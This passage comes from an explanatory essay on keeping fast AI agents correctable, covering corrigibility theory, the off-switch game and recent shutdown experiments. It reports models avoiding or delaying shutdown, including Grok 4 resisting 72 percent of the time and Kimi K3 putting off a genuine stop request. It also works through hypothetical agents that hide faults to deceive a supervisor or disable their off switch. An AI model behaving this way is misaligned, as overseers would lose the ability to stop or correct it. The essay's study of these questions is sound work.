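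Actions also become harder to reverse over time. On the day of the migration, the hospital can go back to its old database and lose almost nothing. A month later, going back would lose the thousands of entries nurses have added to the new one. Similarly, if someone buys shares at a penny and sells them at $30, the purchase may later be cancelled while the sale stands.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending patient records to the wrong person or giving a patient a drug. A person has to approve these actions beforehand, or the agent must not be able to take them. Procedures for undoing other actions also need testing, as Knight found when it removed its new code and made matters worse.

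### What the waiting costs

Pauses for review may give up little of the time that agents save. At 5,000 records a week, the hospital's eighteen-month project covers about 390,000 records, which the agents could convert in six and a half hours. Suppose they must stop after every 60,000 records while the manager checks 300 at random, which takes her five hours. The project then takes about 42 hours. That is more than six times as long as without the stops, but still roughly one working week instead of eighteen months.

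Slow review is a bigger problem for a company whose agents work on thousands of small tasks, each of which has to stop for review. Each task then waits in the reviewer's queue, possibly for much longer than the check itself takes.

Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits. Naked access was popular partly because it allowed faster trading, and a broker that insisted on checks risked losing customers to one that didn't. The SEC responded by applying the same rule to every broker, which removed most of the advantage of skipping checks. Companies that use AI agents mostly set their own limits. A company that loosens them gains speed immediately, but the loss they were meant to prevent may come years later or never. At the company He and colleagues studied, people came to review a smaller share of changes and no disaster followed, so the managers presumably saw little reason to slow down.

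The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a button or similar control. The article generally requires two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

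These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Many agents won't be covered on either date because they don't count as high-risk.

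Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They seem right about how the law's drafters imagined AI, but Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to follow every action, so a system with strict caps, regular pauses and a working way to undo actions could probably comply. The article's weakness is that it doesn't limit how long a correction may take or how much could be lost. Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected their router at any point in those 45 minutes, so a stop button alone would not have saved them.

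## Would a fast agent with consistent goals be safe to leave uncorrected?

An agent with perfect goal retention could convert all 390,000 of the hospital's records and leave the previous address out of every one because it believed that field was optional. A less consistent agent that knew the field was required, but forgot it in one record out of a hundred, would get about 3,900 records wrong. Consistency reduces random error but not systematic error, which grows faster between corrections.

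A one-sentence correction from the manager could stop the first agent from repeating its mistake, if the agent accepted it. But the correction would change what the agent is trying to do, and according to a well-known argument, an agent with a consistent goal has a reason to prevent such changes.

### A chess robot that resists the off switch

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot judges every plan by how much chess will result. It would play less chess if someone changed its goal to checkers, and none if someone turned it off, so it has a reason to prevent both. Foreseeing these effects on its goal is enough to give it that reason, even if it doesn't fear death.

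Omohundro also imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Its owner would be glad if the agent had protected its original goal. But an agent that judges every change by its present goal would also resist the hospital's manager, because the manager, like the arsonist, would give it a different goal.

He allows three exceptions, including an agent that adopts a desire for revenge to deter attackers. None covers an agent whose owner gave it the wrong goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

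The argument is weaker for an agent with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, so staying switched on could help with one goal and hurt another. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when he asks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument. It argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values doesn't tell us much about what it will do with the values it has.

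These objections seem right, but developers still have to produce an agent that cares about being asked, and one trained only to finish its tasks might not care.

### Paying an agent to shut down

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a way to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction. A corrigible agent is disposed to accept correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals. They also require that it not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it tend to repair safety measures that break, and that any new agents it creates be corrigible too.

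"Corrigibility" (2015) studies a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and the programmers choose its utility function. The programmers could reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but an agent rewarded too little has an incentive to prevent people from pressing it, and one rewarded too much has an incentive to get it pressed.

For example, suppose that finishing the migration is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 50 percent chance that the manager will press the button first. With a little effort, which reduces the value of finishing to 9, the agent can hide a fault and cut that chance to 10 percent. With the same effort, it can cause some alarming damage and raise the chance to 90 percent. The agent's expected utility is then:

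| Reward for shutting down | Leave the manager alone | Hide the fault | Cause damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If the reward for being switched off is too low, the agent deceives the manager to stay on, and if it is too high, the agent frightens her into switching it off. A reward of 10 works because it equals what the agent would get by finishing. But if the migration later becomes worth 20, a reward of 10 is too low, and the agent would do better to hide the fault (18.1) than to leave her alone (15).

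A method called utility indifference continuously adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects as much reward from shutting down as from carrying on. Soares and colleagues show that this removes any reason for the agent to spend resources on changing the chance of a shutdown, but that it creates two other problems.

An agent that is compensated for whatever it would lose in a shutdown won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep itself easy to shut down. For example, if it writes software to control heavy machinery, it has no incentive to make the machinery obey the shutdown button.

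The second involves a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The method credits the agent with the value it would expect with the button unpressed, which is now 10, so the agent builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would still gain by misleading people and would look for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In 2015, they concluded that the problem was still unsolved.

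*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach by proposing agents that want to be shut down. An agent that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. The paper argues that the danger of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious, partly because an agent with access to its own off button can press it. This is a reasonable safeguard against disaster, but the hospital would still be relying on an agent that would rather shut down than convert its records.

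### The off-switch game with a slow human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that has an incentive to keep its off switch working. The agent's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the hospital's agent wants to merge records that seem to belong to the same patients. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that merging is worth +10 to the hospital and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10, because the patients are different people with the same name. Acting at once is worth

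0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and stopping is worth 0. If the agent asks a manager who knows the patients, she will approve the good merger and block the bad one, so asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent gains 4 on average by asking, because its human supervisor prevents a loss of 10 in 40 percent of cases. An agent that wanted only to help the hospital would choose to leave her in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in this model, asking a rational human never leaves the agent worse off, and leaves it better off if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

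Their model has no cost of waiting, but it is easy to add one. If waiting for the manager costs *c*, asking is worth 6 − *c*. Once *c* is above 4, the agent prefers to act. If each hour of waiting costs one point, the agent will wait up to four hours for an answer, and less if it is more confident:

| Chance that merging is right | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Longest worthwhile wait |
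|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 6 minutes |

Faster agents may have less reason to wait. If an agent becomes ten times faster and has nothing else to do while it waits, each hour of waiting delays ten times as much work. If the disadvantage of waiting grows in proportion, the four hours shrink to 24 minutes, even though neither the agent's goal nor the manager has changed.

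Careless review also reduces the value of asking. A manager who gets one decision in ten wrong lowers it from 6 to 5. If she approves everything without reading it, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once, so even a few seconds of waiting would make asking the worse choice.

However, a slow supervisor doesn't always lead the agent to act. If a wrong merger meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, acting at once would be worth −34. If waiting then became worse than doing nothing, the agent would leave the records alone. Slow supervision weakens the agent's reason to ask, and this is therefore most dangerous when the agent thinks its action is probably fine and underestimates the damage it could do.

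### What the game takes for granted

In the game, skipping a question and disabling an off switch are the same choice, although the second is usually far worse. The game also has only one decision, one human and an agent that describes its plan truthfully.

The human's decision also has to contain useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human irrationality and any beliefs the agent might have, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that the agent's best strategy also depends on how much utility it loses by sending the human a message, which is similar to the loss from waiting.

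*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when a human and an agent each know things the other doesn't, the agent can sometimes do better by not deferring, even if the human is rational. In the hospital, the agent might have seen a file that proves two records belong to the same patient, while the manager, who hasn't seen it, would reject the merger.

The most serious objection is that an agent that is wrong about people can remain incorrigible even within the framework meant to prevent this, an argument *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Carey. If the agent thinks the manager's decisions are mostly noise, or gives no weight to the possibility that its goal is mistaken, it sees no benefit in asking her. Soares and colleagues had already raised a version of this problem. An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants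 work better, and study people carefully to find out, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

The agent may also have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide. A fast agent could probably read ten years of patient files in less time than the manager takes to answer an email.

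Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept correction only when the agent is unsure about the thing it has got wrong. An agent that is sure previous addresses are optional would not ask about them, even if it were unsure about everything else.

### What consistency makes easier

Consistency also helps supervisors. If an agent drops the same field on every run, a developer will see the fault in the first test, can reproduce it while looking for the cause, and needs only one more run to check the repair. If it drops the field on one run in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. After the repair, she needs about 3,000 more runs, all clean, to be fairly sure the fault is gone.

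She can do all this before the agent works on real records. This matters a great deal for a fast agent, because it may finish in an afternoon tests that would take a person years, and the errors it makes before anyone corrects it do little harm in a test database. A company that knows how its agent fails can also build a check for that failure, which is harder with an erratic agent because it may fail in a new way each time.

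Tests only show how the agent behaves in conditions like those tested. If the agent has a wrong goal that does no harm in those conditions, its consistent pursuit of that goal will look like reliability.

### Do today's agents stop when told?

Some recent experiments tested whether agents accept the simplest correction, an instruction to stop. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, GPT-5 always complied and o3 resisted 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time.

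Thorstad doubts that resisting shutdown shows a deep drive to survive. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models in the original tests had been told to solve the problems and may have treated the shutdown as one more obstacle. But developers select long-task agents for their ability to get around obstacles, so this explanation is only partly reassuring.

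In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They inserted a request to stop at ten points in each of 150 recorded programming tasks and conversations, and observed how seven models responded. They used six kinds of request, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

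Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4 percent on another and 3.6 percent on the third. Individual models varied widely around these averages. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 percent of the time on one set and 11.7 percent on another, so a company that had tested it only on the first would have underestimated how often it failed on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed no more than 0.3 percent of the time on any set.

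Some agents gave the task as their reason for continuing. After the token warning, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out. In another case, it confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but put off shutting down, saying it hadn't submitted its finished work. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons may not be the real ones. The test also didn't carry out the agents' next commands, so it can't show how far an agent would go to keep working, or whether it would have stopped at a second request.

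The signature made a big difference. In earlier trials without it, Fable 5's rate on the hardest set of tasks was 23 percent and Qwen's was 47.5 percent. Ignoring an unsigned request isn't necessarily a fault, because anyone can type "stop" into a file that an agent will read. When the researchers planted such requests in the agents' data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A stranger could stop an agent that accepts every correction, but if the agent distrusts them all, its owner can't stop it either. As with the book-loving agent and the arsonist, the agent needs to know who is asking, and a signature can show that in a fraction of a second.

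### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley, who also worked on *ShutdownMod*, wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make the agent easy to shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer converting 500 records in an hour to converting 400 in an hour, but would have no preference between either of these and converting 2,000 in four hours.

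In an example with numbers, an agent has a 50 percent chance of being shut down after one hour, when its work will be worth 10, and otherwise runs for five hours and produces work worth 50. It could spend some effort, worth 1 in either case, to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 percent:

| | If it runs for one hour | If it runs for five hours | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk of shutdown | 10 | 50 | 30 |
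| Spend effort to avoid it | 9 | 49 | 45 |

An ordinary agent chooses by the last column, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares only results of the same length, and resisting is worse in both of those columns, so it has no reason to resist. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent trained this way ignores how likely each length is when it chooses what to do. The proposal therefore relies on *incomplete* preferences, which an agent would not have if its preferences were fully coherent, as some people recommend for reliability.

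*The Shutdown Problem*, a post that sets out an earlier version of the idea, suggests training such an agent by giving it less reward each time it repeats a run of the same length. The agent then learns to vary the length at random while still doing as well as it can at each length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents in small grid-shaped worlds.

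Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) have since extended the tests to language models. In situations unlike those in training, the models could give something up to influence when shutdown would happen. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. After training, it almost never was. These results are promising but early. Language models usually choose at random according to these probabilities, so the trained Qwen model would still interfere about three times in ten.

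Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much performance. In one of the grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button to continue for longer. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a trained one presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues report that their trained agents scored 11 to 18 percent higher on "usefulness" than ordinary ones. But this measure compares each agent with the best possible result for a run of the same length, so stopping early doesn't lower an agent's score.

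How much this matters depends on the job. The hospital can decide how long the migration runs, so an agent with no preference about its length would do fine. The objection is stronger for an agent that has to keep itself running, for example by renewing the lease on its own server.

Even if the proposal works perfectly, someone still has to decide to shut the agent down. Knight Capital's router did nothing to prevent its operators from disconnecting it, but they didn't do so in time. A fast agent that willingly accepts correction is easier to stop, but its supervisor won't notice a fault any sooner.

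### Rules, doubts and questions

Following rules depends less on a human responding quickly than the other dispositions that could make an agent reliable without a single unified goal. While everyone is asleep, an agent can apply, 60,000 times an hour, a rule never to delete a source record before someone has tested the copy. The rule also protects the hospital from mistakes nobody predicted, because the source records are still there to restore from.

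But the agent may misinterpret its rules, as some of Sumner's agents did with his instruction to make Bun's code compile. Omohundro expects a powerful agent to look for ways around a rule that conflicts with its goal, perhaps by building a second agent that the rule doesn't cover. A rule is probably safer if the agent cares about following it for its own sake, or if a program outside the agent enforces it.

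If an agent can recognise when it is unsure, people have fewer cases to review, but the number still grows with the agent's speed. An agent that is unsure about one action in 1,000 and takes 60,000 an hour will ask 60 questions an hour, which is already too many for the reviewer in the earlier example. It can ask far fewer by grouping similar questions. If 500 records raise the same doubt about duplicate names, it needs only one answer.

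Stopping to ask also works even if nobody replies quickly, as long as stopping is safe. The agent can set aside the doubtful records and convert the others while it waits. It then loses less by waiting, so it has a stronger reason to ask in the off-switch game.

Developers' guidelines for their models have moved in this direction. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Claude is asked not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, whether or not it doubts its own judgment. An agent that followed these guidelines would let the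 manager stop it even when the calculation in the off-switch game favoured carrying on.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec of September 2025, agents working on their own should keep to an agreed scope, which must include a time at which the agent will stop unless an authorised person renews it. If a supervisor doesn't answer, the work is delayed, whereas agents usually continue unsupervised until somebody intervenes.

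Stopping can also do harm. If the hospital's ordering agent is unsure which vaccine to buy and the last doses run out tonight, waiting for the manager until Monday could be worse than buying the wrong brand. For cases like this, someone has to either decide beforehand what the agent should do when nobody answers or be available to answer.
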